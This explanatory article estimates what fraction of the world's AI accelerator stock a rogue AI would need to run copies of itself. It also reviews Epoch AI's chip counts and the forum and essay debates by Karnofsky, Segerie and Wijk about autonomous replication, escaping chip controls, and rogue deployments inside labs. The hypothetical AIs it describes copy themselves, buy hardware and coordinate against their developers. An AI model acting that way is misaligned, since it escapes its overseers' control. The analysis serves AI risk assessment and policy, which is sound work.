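# The world's stock of AI chips as a measure of how much computing power a rogue AI would need

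## What is being measured, and in what units

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developer and its operators and is outside their control. The most capable AI models run on AI chips, also called AI accelerators, which are processors designed for training and running AI models. One way to gauge a rogue AI's computing needs is to express the chips needed to keep some number of copies of the model running as a fraction of all the AI chips in the world.

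Interest in the ratio comes from policy. AI chips are physical goods made by a handful of companies, and governments already treat them as strategic. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks AI hardware. Some people ask whether chip controls could also hold back a rogue AI. The answer depends partly on what share of the world's chips it would need. If it needed a tenth of them, controls that covered a little over 90% of the stock would leave it short. But even controls that covered 99.9% would leave out a hundred times as many chips as it needed if it could run on one chip in a hundred thousand.

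### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip that performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, and these make up nearly all the work of running an AI model. Leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The usual point of reference is the H100, a Hopper chip that Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000. Engineers rate a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. Each chip also has fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI describes as the chip's most expensive component. Because a large model does not fit on one chip, links connect each chip to its neighbours.

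A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer passes text through the model, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the weights, repeating this for weeks. Frontier training projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights to turn an input into an output without changing them. Running a model once takes far less hardware than training it, and the work divides easily, since two racks of chips in different cities can each run the same model without exchanging anything.

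The ratio's numerator is the number of chips needed for inference, that is, to keep copies of a finished model running. It leaves out the additional chips a rogue AI would need to train a successor. The denominator includes chips that their owners currently use for training, since the same accelerators can usually do both jobs.

### The H100-equivalent

The stock of AI chips is commonly measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than in number of chips, because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

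A chip weaker than the H100 counts as less than one H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that one H100e corresponds to about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so a million Trainium2s come to roughly 670,000 H100e. It also estimates Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to about 530,000 H100e.

The "8-bit" in the definition is the number of bits used to represent each number, which determines its precision. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a speed rating has to specify the format. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because the format is now widely used for inference and major labs also use it for training. A different choice would usually have little effect on comparisons between chips, since their speeds tend to rise and fall together as the format changes.

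The installed stock is the total of all the accelerators in the world, measured in this unit. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that Epoch AI's total was above 15 million H100e in January 2026, and it has grown since. That figure counts chips that manufacturers have delivered. Some of them wait months for a data center with power, so the number of operating chips is lower, and anyone citing a share of "the stock" should specify which count they used.

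A more serious weakness of the unit is that it measures peak arithmetic but leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI calls it an "imperfect proxy", and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that memory bandwidth can hold back a chip with high advertised FLOPS. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) uses in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to compare chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

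The two measures give very different results. Nvidia's GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, which makes it 2.5 H100e. On the index, it has roughly 25 times an H100's capacity for agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out step by step, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The links between chips account for part of the gap. Nvidia sells nearly the same silicon in groups of 72 chips and in groups of eight, and the index gives each chip in the larger group about 1.9 times the capacity. The world total also grew 4.6 times in one year on the index but only 2.6 times in 8-bit computing power, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). The 25-fold figure comes from a model of typical workloads and would change under other assumptions, but assumptions alone can't explain a tenfold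 gap. The gap arises from how a language model produces text.

### How a language model runs

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context length is the number of tokens it takes into account while it works.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the case of running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-weight model that anyone can download, on an Nvidia rack that joins 72 GB200 chips. The operator first has to load the weights into the chips' memory. At half a byte per weight, they take up 500 gigabytes. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, or about 186 gigabytes per chip, so storing the weights alone takes three chips.

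The chips next process all the input tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill, and store the intermediate results in the KV cache (short for "keys and values") so that they don't have to recompute the whole text for every new token. For an input of 8,000 tokens, the cache takes about 280 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the weights. It grows in proportion to the context, reaching about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on data the chips have already fetched, so its speed is limited by how fast they can do arithmetic.

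Then the model produces its output one token at a time, in the stage called decode. For each token, the chips must read the weights and the KV cache from memory again, and they do little arithmetic on each number they read. Memory speed therefore limits the speed of decode, which is why a unit based on peak arithmetic can be so far off. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes just under 0.9 milliseconds. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, reading the weights alone takes about 870 milliseconds.

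If the rack served a single user, nearly all of that reading would go into one stream of text. Operators avoid the waste by batching: they serve many requests at once, so that each pass through the weights yields one new token for every request in the batch. As imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains, the users share the weights but each still brings a separate KV cache. Epoch AI reduces the whole process to a short formula. For B simultaneous requests, each with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the time to finish the batch is whichever is longer:

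- memory time: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds
- arithmetic time: 1.5 × B milliseconds

With one request, the batch takes about 870 milliseconds. With a hundred, it takes about 919, so the rack does a hundred times the work in 6% more time. Above around 870 requests, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and a bigger batch only makes everyone wait longer. Long contexts lower the limit sharply, to about 130 requests with inputs of 25,000 tokens.

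These idealised times are too optimistic. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs of a sister model, the best fit had the chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed. The reasoning about sharing still holds, because a real rack also has to read the weights whether it is serving one request or hundreds.

### Copies and what each one costs

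For the ratio, a copy of a model means one running stream of the model's work with its own context. Copies can share weights and hardware, because batching lets a rack with one set of weights run hundreds of streams at once. The population is the number of copies running at the same time. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why this number matters. If only a few human-level systems could run at once, the world just after their invention would look much as it did before. A hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

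Hardware per copy is an average, calculated by dividing the H100e in a system by the number of copies it keeps running. It varies even for one model on one machine, because an operator can run more copies if each works more slowly. Test results that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November 2026 give an idea of the range. With five simultaneous requests, one of Nvidia's newest 72-chip systems produced about 161 tokens per second for each user, Nexithon Technologies reports. With 1,536 requests, the same class of machine produced about 61 times as much text in total, but each user got only 32 tokens per second and the first word could take nine seconds to appear. Each copy in theNexithon example with more requests therefore uses far less hardware but works at a fifth of the speed. Figures for hardware per copy can be compared only if they come with a speed and a context length.

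### The ratio

With these terms in place the ratio is simple:

share of the stock = N × c / S

If a rogue AI runs N copies, each needing c H100e of hardware, and the installed stock is S H100e, the copies need a fraction N × c / S of the stock. For example, with invented figures of 200,000 copies, 0.5 H100e per copy and a stock of 10 million H100e, the copies need 200,000 × 0.5 = 100,000 H100e, or 1% of the stock.

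An error in any of the three inputs makes the share wrong by the same factor. If each copy needs ten times as much hardware as estimated, the share is ten times higher. If the stock doubles while the other two inputs stay the same, the share halves. A percentage without a date is therefore not very informative when the stock is growing fast.

The same equation can also convert a quantity of chips into a number of copies. A thousandth of the invented stock is 10,000 H100e, enough for 20,000 copies. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made this calculation for the legitimate economy. They estimated that the chips produced over the following two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models of the day, or billions running cheaper ones.

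Li and Bye counted in GB300-equivalents, and the choice of unit matters more than it seems to. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one GB300 can run 50 copies. It counts as 2.5 H100e, so each copy needs 0.05 H100e, and the 200,000 copies in the example need 4,000 GB300s, or 0.1% of the stock. If an H100 has a twenty-fifth of the GB300's capacity for this work, it runs two copies. Each copy then needs 0.5 H100e, and the same 200,000 copies need 100,000 H100s, or 1% of the stock. The share is ten times larger because a GB300 runs 25 times as many copies as an H100 but counts as only 2.5 H100e. A share in H100e is therefore meaningful only if the type of chip running the copies is also stated.

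## Three views of what the world's chip stock says about a rogue AI

People have mostly argued about this ratio in forum comments, blog posts and footnotes, and many of the figures are rough. Some think the world has so many AI chips that the stock sets no practical limit on a rogue AI. Others grant that a small population of rogue AIs might survive, but expect lawful users to have far more chips and therefore to run far more copies of AI systems. A third group suggests that a share of the world's chips is the wrong thing to measure. These positions overlap, and some writers make arguments for two of them.

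### A stock too large to be a limit

The shortest argument for this view is a calculation about *AI 2027*, a scenario the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the world in AI development. In January 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 becomes able to survive and copy itself without human help. In *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, a forum post about the scenario, one reader objected that Agent-2 seemed to need so much computing power that it could copy itself to only a few servers.

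A commenter answered with two figures. OpenBrain has roughly 15% of the world's AI computing power, and if it used all of that, it could run something like a million copies of Agent-2 at once. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share for a single copy:

0.15 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000015, or about one part in 7 million

The commenter rounded this to one ten-millionth. *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projected that the world would have 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. One ten-millionth of that would be four H100e. The commenter did not know how many servers of that size exist but guessed "a lot".

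Both inputs are uncertain, because the commenter was quoting the million from memory and the 15% belongs to an invented company. But the conclusion can hold even if they are far off. If a copy needed a hundred times as much hardware, it would still take only a hundred-thousandth of the stock. Dean's own figures support this view more strongly than the comment does. He expects the leading company to run about a million copies of a much stronger model by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on only 6% of its computing power.

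That calculation concerns a single copy. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued in 2022 that the hardware for an enormous population would exist too. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trains the first system that can do a human's intellectual work could therefore use the same computing power to run a great many copies. Karnofsky drew on "biological anchors", a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing such a system would need, and he made three assumptions:

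- The system arrives around 2036.
- Training it takes 10^30 operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.

Dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computing that trained the system could run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this with 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and with more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. He treated the figure as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on existing hardware. He argued that AIs numbering in the billions would threaten civilization even if none of them were smarter than a person.

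Karnofsky's training figure is the most out of date. *AI 2027* estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so Karnofsky's training run is 50,000 times larger. Even OpenBrain's fictional new data centers are for training runs of 10^28 operations. Using 10^28 in Karnofsky's formula, with the same computing power per copy, reduces the result from 300 million copy-years to 3 million. Running his 300 million copies would also have taken roughly the entire world stock of AI chips in January 2026, because an H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and the copies would keep 15 million H100s fully busy.

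Many people now think his date is too late, and an earlier arrival would mean fewer chips. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, reasoned that short timelines allow for millions of AIs, or tens of millions at best. Amodei makes Karnofsky's argument with smaller numbers. He expects the resources that train a powerful model to be able to run "millions of instances of it", which matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. But he expects each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which makes up for some of the difference. A million copies at ten times human speed could do the work of ten million at human speed, at least where nothing else limits them.

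The assumption of a fixed running cost also looks weaker now. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that gives better answers when it uses more computing on each one. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this can reduce the number of copies. If developers improve their models by using a hundred times as much computing on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the same point. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might even cost more to run than a human worker costs to employ. In that case the copies could not earn enough to pay for more copies, at least at first, and the growth Karnofsky describes, from hundreds of millions to billions, would be delayed.

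The claim that a cluster big enough to train a frontier model can run a very large population of copies still holds, but it applies to a developer's own hardware. A rogue AI on leftover chips would be in a different position. Karnofsky's population is also hard to reconcile with the forum estimate. If each copy needs a ten-millionth of the stock, all the AI chips in the world could run ten million copies, and 300 million copies would need thirty times the chips that exist. The forum estimate is good evidence that a few copies, or even a few thousand, would take a negligible share of the stock, but it doesn't support the same conclusion for a population on the scale of humanity.

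### Lawful users would have far more chips

A large stock also works against a rogue AI, because most of it runs other people's systems. This argument came up in a discussion of autonomous replication and adaptation, which is an AI's ability to copy itself, keep itself running and adjust to its surroundings without human help. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Charbel-Raphael Segerie (2024) warned that policymakers were neglecting the danger. He expected the number of rogue copies to level off at some point, but worried that a population that persisted at any size would come under selection pressure and grow more dangerous.

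A commenter on the post called this a weak threat model. The commenter argued that, to stay relevant, rogue AIs would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading labs were improving their models, "but with far fewer computational resources". The commenter applied this argument only to models at or slightly above human level and thought that superintelligent systems could overcome the disadvantage.

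Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher who has worked on METR's tests of autonomous AI agents, disagreed about whether rogue AIs would survive, because he thought it might be quite tough to shut down every rogue operation. He agreed about their scale, which he said it was "certainly possible" to limit. He would be surprised if rogue agents could compete with legitimate users who had many more chips, and he explicitly did not claim that they would get 5% or more of the world's GPUs. He thought the world could deny them access to most of the chip supply, and that their position would get worse as companies and governments handled newer and better chips more carefully.

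Wijk's position is compatible with the ten-millionth estimate. If controls kept a rogue AI away from 99.99% of the stock, the remaining ten-thousandth would still be enough to run a thousand copies. But a developer with 15% of the stock would have 1,500 times as many chips and could run 1.5 million copies of the same model. That advantage will reassure people who fear being outnumbered, though a thousand copies will still alarm anyone who thinks one survivor is too many.

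Another commenter in the same discussion gave an economic reason to expect the gap to last. Companies will run profitable agents, and competition among them should push the price of an agent's work down towards the cost of the computing it uses. A rogue population selling similar work would then earn little more than its running costs, so it would grow more slowly. This standard argument about competitive markets applies best to ordinary services. Such competition would not restrain an AI with another source of income.

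The comparison also assumes that lawful users put their chips to work. One participant worried that developers might want to slow down because of the risks, and that rogue AIs could then outpace them. Karnofsky had described an extreme version, in which humans restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power. He described the idle remainder with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Wijk allows for this by limiting his claim about competition to cases where no slowdown or regulatory obstacle holds legitimate users back. A plausible but untested answer is that governments able to slow every major developer could probably also agree on strict limits for everyone else.

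One commenter in the discussion objected more boldly that rogue AIs might end up with more computing power than the labs, especially if the labs obeyed the law. The commenter suggested that an AI might come to control more than 90% of the internet, but gave no calculation for the figure. Most computers on the internet contain no AI accelerators, so even if the figure were right, we could infer little from it about the stock of AI chips.

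Karnofsky's objection about loyalties is harder to answer. Comparisons between a rogue population and lawful users assume that the lawful users' AI systems are on the human side. He argues that if those systems had their own goals and were willing to coordinate with the rogue ones, the balance of power between companies and governments would not help. The 1.5 million copies in the example would then count for the rogue side, or at best for neither.

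### Reasons to measure something else

Some doubts about the ratio are technical and arise because the H100e doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. Dean counts the world's chips by processing performance but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many copies a company could run.

Links between machines can matter as much. Wijk considered a model with 10 trillion weights at one byte each, too large for any single server. He split it across 20 servers with eight H100s each and assumed an ordinary network connection of one gigabyte per second between them. Each token requires the servers to pass on about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results, so the network can carry at most 30,000 tokens per second. Wijk halved that to be realistic. At 15,000 tokens per second, each server does about 3.75 × 10^15 operations per second, which he put at 20–25% of its capacity, so a count in H100e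 would overstate what the chips could do by a factor of four or five. He called the arrangement "borderline" and warned that he had reconstructed the calculations in a hurry. He thought the limit might become "quite harsh" for models that use a smaller fraction of their weights on each token.

The example also exposes a gap in the ten-millionth estimate, which averages over a fleet where many copies share each set of weights. A single copy cannot run on its average share if the weights don't fit there. Wijk's model needs 160 H100s to run at all, whether they serve one copy or hundreds. That is one part in 250,000 of a world stock of 40 million H100e, or 40 times the commenter's figure. The share is still very small, but the reader who first objected to *AI 2027* was counting servers, and the number of suitable machines could be much smaller than the number of chips suggests.

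Large companies face a similar problem. One contributor to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a forum thread on AI hardware, thought OpenAI would need a new generation of Nvidia racks to serve the next size of model to all its users, while Google and Anthropic could do so sooner on Google's TPUs. If that is right, a company can own a lot of peak computing power and still lack the machines to serve a particular model.

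Another doubt is whether the ratio is relevant to an AI that already has hardware, since a model inside an AI company runs on some of the largest clusters in the world. The commenter who dismissed Segerie's threat model was more concerned about the millions of models that people will deploy deliberately, including to build better AI. Wijk limited his claims to rogue agents operating independently and set aside sabotage from within a lab. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue deployments among the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. For such an agent, the relevant denominator is the developer's own stock of chips. It would need no one else's, so a small ratio to the world's stock would not indicate whether the risk is high or low.

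The ratio also treats every copy as equal. Carl Shulman pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that computing power can train larger AIs as well as run more copies of an existing one. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much computing power to run a model improves it about as much as using five times as much for its initial training. The amount used to run a model can vary widely. OpenAI's o3 has used 10,000 times as much as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The same chips might therefore run a million copies that answer quickly or ten thousand that use a hundred times as much computing power on each task. Which group is more dangerous depends on the work, because extra computing power helps most, according to Ord, with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time.

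Karnofsky contrasts his own case with an older, more extreme one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers" in areas such as research, persuasion and strategy. If one such system could outwit everybody else, it would hardly matter whether it had one copy or a million.

The technical doubts are easier to accommodate. Measuring the hardware each copy needs on real machines, with their actual memory and links, can correct for them while keeping the ratio. Such measurements can't correct for an AI that already occupies its developer's fleet, or for one copy that is worth a million others. The ratio is informative about a rogue AI that is outside its developer's systems, has abilities not too far from human, and gains influence as the number of copies grows.

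### The quantities in dispute

Within those bounds, people can agree on the size of the stock and still draw opposite conclusions from its growth. Each new chip shrinks the share of the stock that one copy of a rogue AI needs, which supports the view that the stock sets no limit. But if most new chips go to a few large developers, a rogue population falls further behind them, as Wijk expects. Who owns the chips therefore matters as much as how many there are. Dean projects that each of the two or three leading AI companies will use 15–20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% in early 2025. That concentration would widen lawful users' lead, but it would also make more chips available to any model that went rogue inside one of those companies.

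Estimates of the hardware needed to run each copy differ by a factor of about 80, from a twentieth of an H100 (Karnofsky) to about four H100e (the forum estimate). Neither explicitly allows for models that think longer. The population needed is even more uncertain. Segerie worried about any population that lasts, however small, while Karnofsky had in mind one that could rival humanity. Counting chips can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the copies could do.

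How much of the chip stock controls would cover is also disputed. Covering 90% of 40 million H100e would leave 4 million uncontrolled, enough to run a million copies of the AI at four H100e each, while covering 99.9% would leave 40,000, enough for ten thousand copies. Wijk's description of what the world could deny to rogue AIs, "most of the GPU supply", fits both cases.

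## How many AI chips exist, and how fast the number grows

Chip makers seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell, so any figure for the world's stock is an estimate. Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database, the most complete public source, estimates chip numbers from the makers' revenue. Makers had delivered about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, according to the database. The total was probably a little over 30 million by the middle of 2026, though fewer chips were running on either date.

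### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the computing power in the database, and they show the method best. Epoch AI goes through five steps:

1. It takes the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for its data center division and keeps the "Compute" part, dropping "Networking", which is mostly cables and switches. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, that left $102.3 billion out of $115.3 billion.
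2. It removes 1–5% for software and cloud services.
3. It splits the rest among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia tells investors. Blackwell chips, for instance, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of data center revenue. A quarter later they made up nearly 70% of compute revenue.
4. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to get a number of chips.
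5. It multiplies that number by the model's rating in H100e.

In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold about $23.3 billion worth of B300s, its newest Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's quarterly table of January 2026. At $43,000 each, that is about 541,000 chips. A B300 counts as 2.53 H100e, so the quarter's sales added 1.37 million H100e to the stock.

The third step matters because a dollar buys very different amounts of computing power in different chips. At the table's prices, one H100e costs about $17,000 when bought as B300s, $25,000 as H100s, and $80,000 as H20s. The H20 is a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. A billion dollars of revenue therefore represents about 12,500 H100e if it came from H20s and about 59,000 if it came from B300s.

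Prices are the other large unknown. Epoch AI collects them from press reports and analysts, who often disagree. Some quote the price of a bare chip, while others quote a chip's share of the price of a complete server. In one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the chips inside it. Nvidia sells only some of its chips in complete servers, so part of this extra money goes to Nvidia and part to companies such as Dell. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for this uncertainty, using $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024.

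To account for uncertainty in its inputs, Epoch AI draws a random value from each input's range, repeats this many times, and reports the median result with a 90% interval. For the B300s in the example, the interval runs from 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, most intervals in the database extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median.

The number of Google's TPUs takes more steps to estimate, because Google buys them from the chip designer Broadcom and does not publish how many. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Custom AI processors made up roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of it to Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then allowing for Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000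 to make sells for $2,500.

This puts the TPUv7 at about $12,000. Two outside reports are close to that, at $12,000 and $13,000, but one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. At that price, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

### Which estimates are firm

The estimates for Nvidia's chips are the firmest because they can be checked against totals from its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, which rounding can't explain. Epoch AI suspects that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper or that its Blackwell prices are a little high.

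The discrepancy is larger in H100e than in number of chips, because each missing Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e. Using Huang's numbers would remove 0.3 million H100e of Hoppers and add about 1.2 million H100e of Blackwells, for a net gain of roughly 0.9 million, or about 5% of the world's stock at the time.

Amazon's chips have been the least reliable part of the count. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It based this on satellite images and company statements about two large data centers, and on a guess at the share of all Trainium2s they held. In a note in the table of 28 January, Epoch said it was relatively confident that the total was above 2 million. Eight days later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", so the first estimate was too high, at about 1.8 times the announced number.

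Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number, a correction that lowered the world total by only about 0.7 million H100e, or less than 4%. The word "landed" leaves some doubt about whether Amazon meant delivered or working chips. In February 2026, Epoch AI left out Amazon's newer Trainium3 chip because there was too little evidence about it.

The count of Huawei chips relies on outside estimates, which conflict. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips and the broker Bernstein about 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000. Epoch AI thinks the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, and it favors SemiAnalysis's estimate because that analysis is more detailed. Even if 200,000 were the correct total, the estimate of the world's stock would fall by only around 2%.

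AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and its ordinary server processors together, so sales of the AI chips are hard to separate out. Epoch AI bases its estimate on AMD's statement that the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

Epoch AI's count leaves out Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi, the products of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and Meta's own accelerators. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of these, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Epoch AI estimates that all these missing chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, based partly on fairly shallow research. The count also excludes gaming cards and every chip from before 2022. These omissions make the stock look smaller than it is, and a rogue AI's share of it slightly larger.

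The world total is probably more reliable than most of the figures that make it up, because an overestimate for one chip can offset an underestimate for another. An error shared by many entries, such as a wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices, would not cancel out. But even a 1.5-fold error in the total would matter little compared with the 80-fold disagreement between Karnofsky and the forum estimate about how much hardware each copy of the AI needs.

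### The stock, delivered and running

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of 15 million H100e. Within weeks, Epoch AI estimated the total for the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Part of the difference is due to timing, because Nvidia's accounts ran only to October 2025 when Epoch AI made the announcement, and chipmakers were by then delivering more than a million H100e a month.

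The table below adds up Epoch AI's quarterly figures, with Amazon's numbers lowered to match its disclosure. The last two columns show how many chips would be running if each took three or six months to enter service.

| Date | Delivered (million H100e) | Running after a 3-month wait | Running after a 6-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| End of 2024 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
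| Mid-2025 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| End of 2025 | about 20 | about 16 | about 12 |
| Mid-2026 | about 32 | about 25 | about 20 |

The last row, about 32 million, is the 12.2 million of mid-2025 multiplied by the 2.6-fold growth that Li found. If quarterly sales instead kept growing at 2.5 times a year from their level in late 2025, the first half of 2026 added about 13 million H100e to the 20 million already delivered, for a total of about 33 million. The closeness of the two estimates suggests the arithmetic is right, but both start from Epoch AI's data and would share its errors.

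Older figures often cover Nvidia alone. The same table shows that Nvidia had delivered about 3.5 million H100e by the end of September 2024 and 4.7 million by the end of December. Assuming a three-month wait between delivery and use, roughly 4 million H100e of its chips were running in early 2025. The 20 million for the end of the year counts deliveries from all companies, whether or not the chips were running, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

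Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* acknowledges a lag between when Nvidia records a sale and when the customer can use the chip. The length of this lag is uncertain and probably varies a good deal between sites. Electricity is one reason to expect long waits. The 15 million H100e in the January announcement would draw more than 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, about twice the average consumption of New York City. According to Epoch AI, a data center typically draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it.

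Because the stock of AI chips grows quickly, a delay of a few months between delivery and use leaves a substantial share of them idle. If the stock multiplies by g each year and chips wait t years before use, the fraction in service is 1 / g^t. With g at 2.6, a three-month wait leaves 21% of all delivered chips idle, and a six-month wait leaves 38% idle. With the six-month wait, the same population of rogue copies would take 1.6 times as large a share of the running chips as of the delivered ones. The running chips are the better denominator for estimating what could happen on a particular day, since idle chips can't run copies. The delivered total is a fair guide to what will be running a few months later.

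### Why old chips hardly matter

Epoch AI does not subtract broken or retired chips. This omission is minor because the number of chips is growing rapidly, even though Epoch AI estimates that a chip lasts only three to six years.

Chips more than four years old are the stock as it stood four years ago. If the stock has since grown by a factor of 2.5 each year, they make up 1 / 2.5^4 of today's total, or about 2.6%. If chips last only three years, the share past that age is 6.4%. The actual numbers are consistent with this. Chips in the database from before 2024 total 1.6 million H100e, so scrapping all of them would have cut the total at the end of 2025 by only 8%.

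Early failures reduce the working stock a little more, because they also affect new chips. If a hypothetical 5% of chips failed each year and nobody repaired them, roughly 5% of the stock would be broken, because at this rate of growth the average chip is only about 13 months old.

If growth slowed to 1.3 times a year, both corrections would become large. Chips more than four years old would make up 35% of all deliveries, so a count that ignored retirements would be far too high.

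### How fast sales and the stock grow

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that look inconsistent. The earlier analysis found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found growth of 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is below that interval.

Both figures describe the computing power that makers sell each quarter, although the earlier one appears under a headline about total capacity. The earlier analysis takes the logarithm of each quarter's sales, which turns steady growth into a straight line, then fits a line and measures its slope. The result depends heavily on which quarter the data starts in. Sales in the table rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, nearly six times as much, as Nvidia's H100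 arrived and ChatGPT set off a rush to buy it. Starting the line in 2024 instead of 2022 leaves out that surge.

The slower rate already appears in the older data. Sales in the table grew from 0.92 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6 times a year. An even older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia and starts in 2019, shows total computing power growing about 2.3 times a year. 2023 was the unusual period, so 2.5 times a year is the better guide to the present.

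The stock follows sales with a delay. Over any year it grows by a factor of

1 + (sales during the year) / (stock at the start of the year)

The world's stock of AI chips began 2025 at 6.7 million H100e, and makers sold about 13.3 million more that year, so the stock tripled, as Epoch AI also found. It grew faster than sales because it started the year small, after years of very low sales. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock will settle towards the same rate. Li's figure of 2.6 times for the year to mid-2026 suggests that it nearly has.

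A population that needed 100,000 H100e would have taken 1.5% of the delivered stock at the end of 2024, 0.5% at the end of 2025 and about 0.3% in mid-2026.

It is hard to tell whether growth is slowing further. Epoch AI sees some signs of it, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Even so, its data center revenue for that quarter was 117% higher than a year before, according to *Now, compute is revenue* (Kelly, 2026). Blackwell chips dominated sales in both years and cost about $17,000 per H100e at Epoch AI's prices. If those prices held, Nvidia sold roughly 2.2 times as much computing power as a year earlier, a little below the trend for the whole market.

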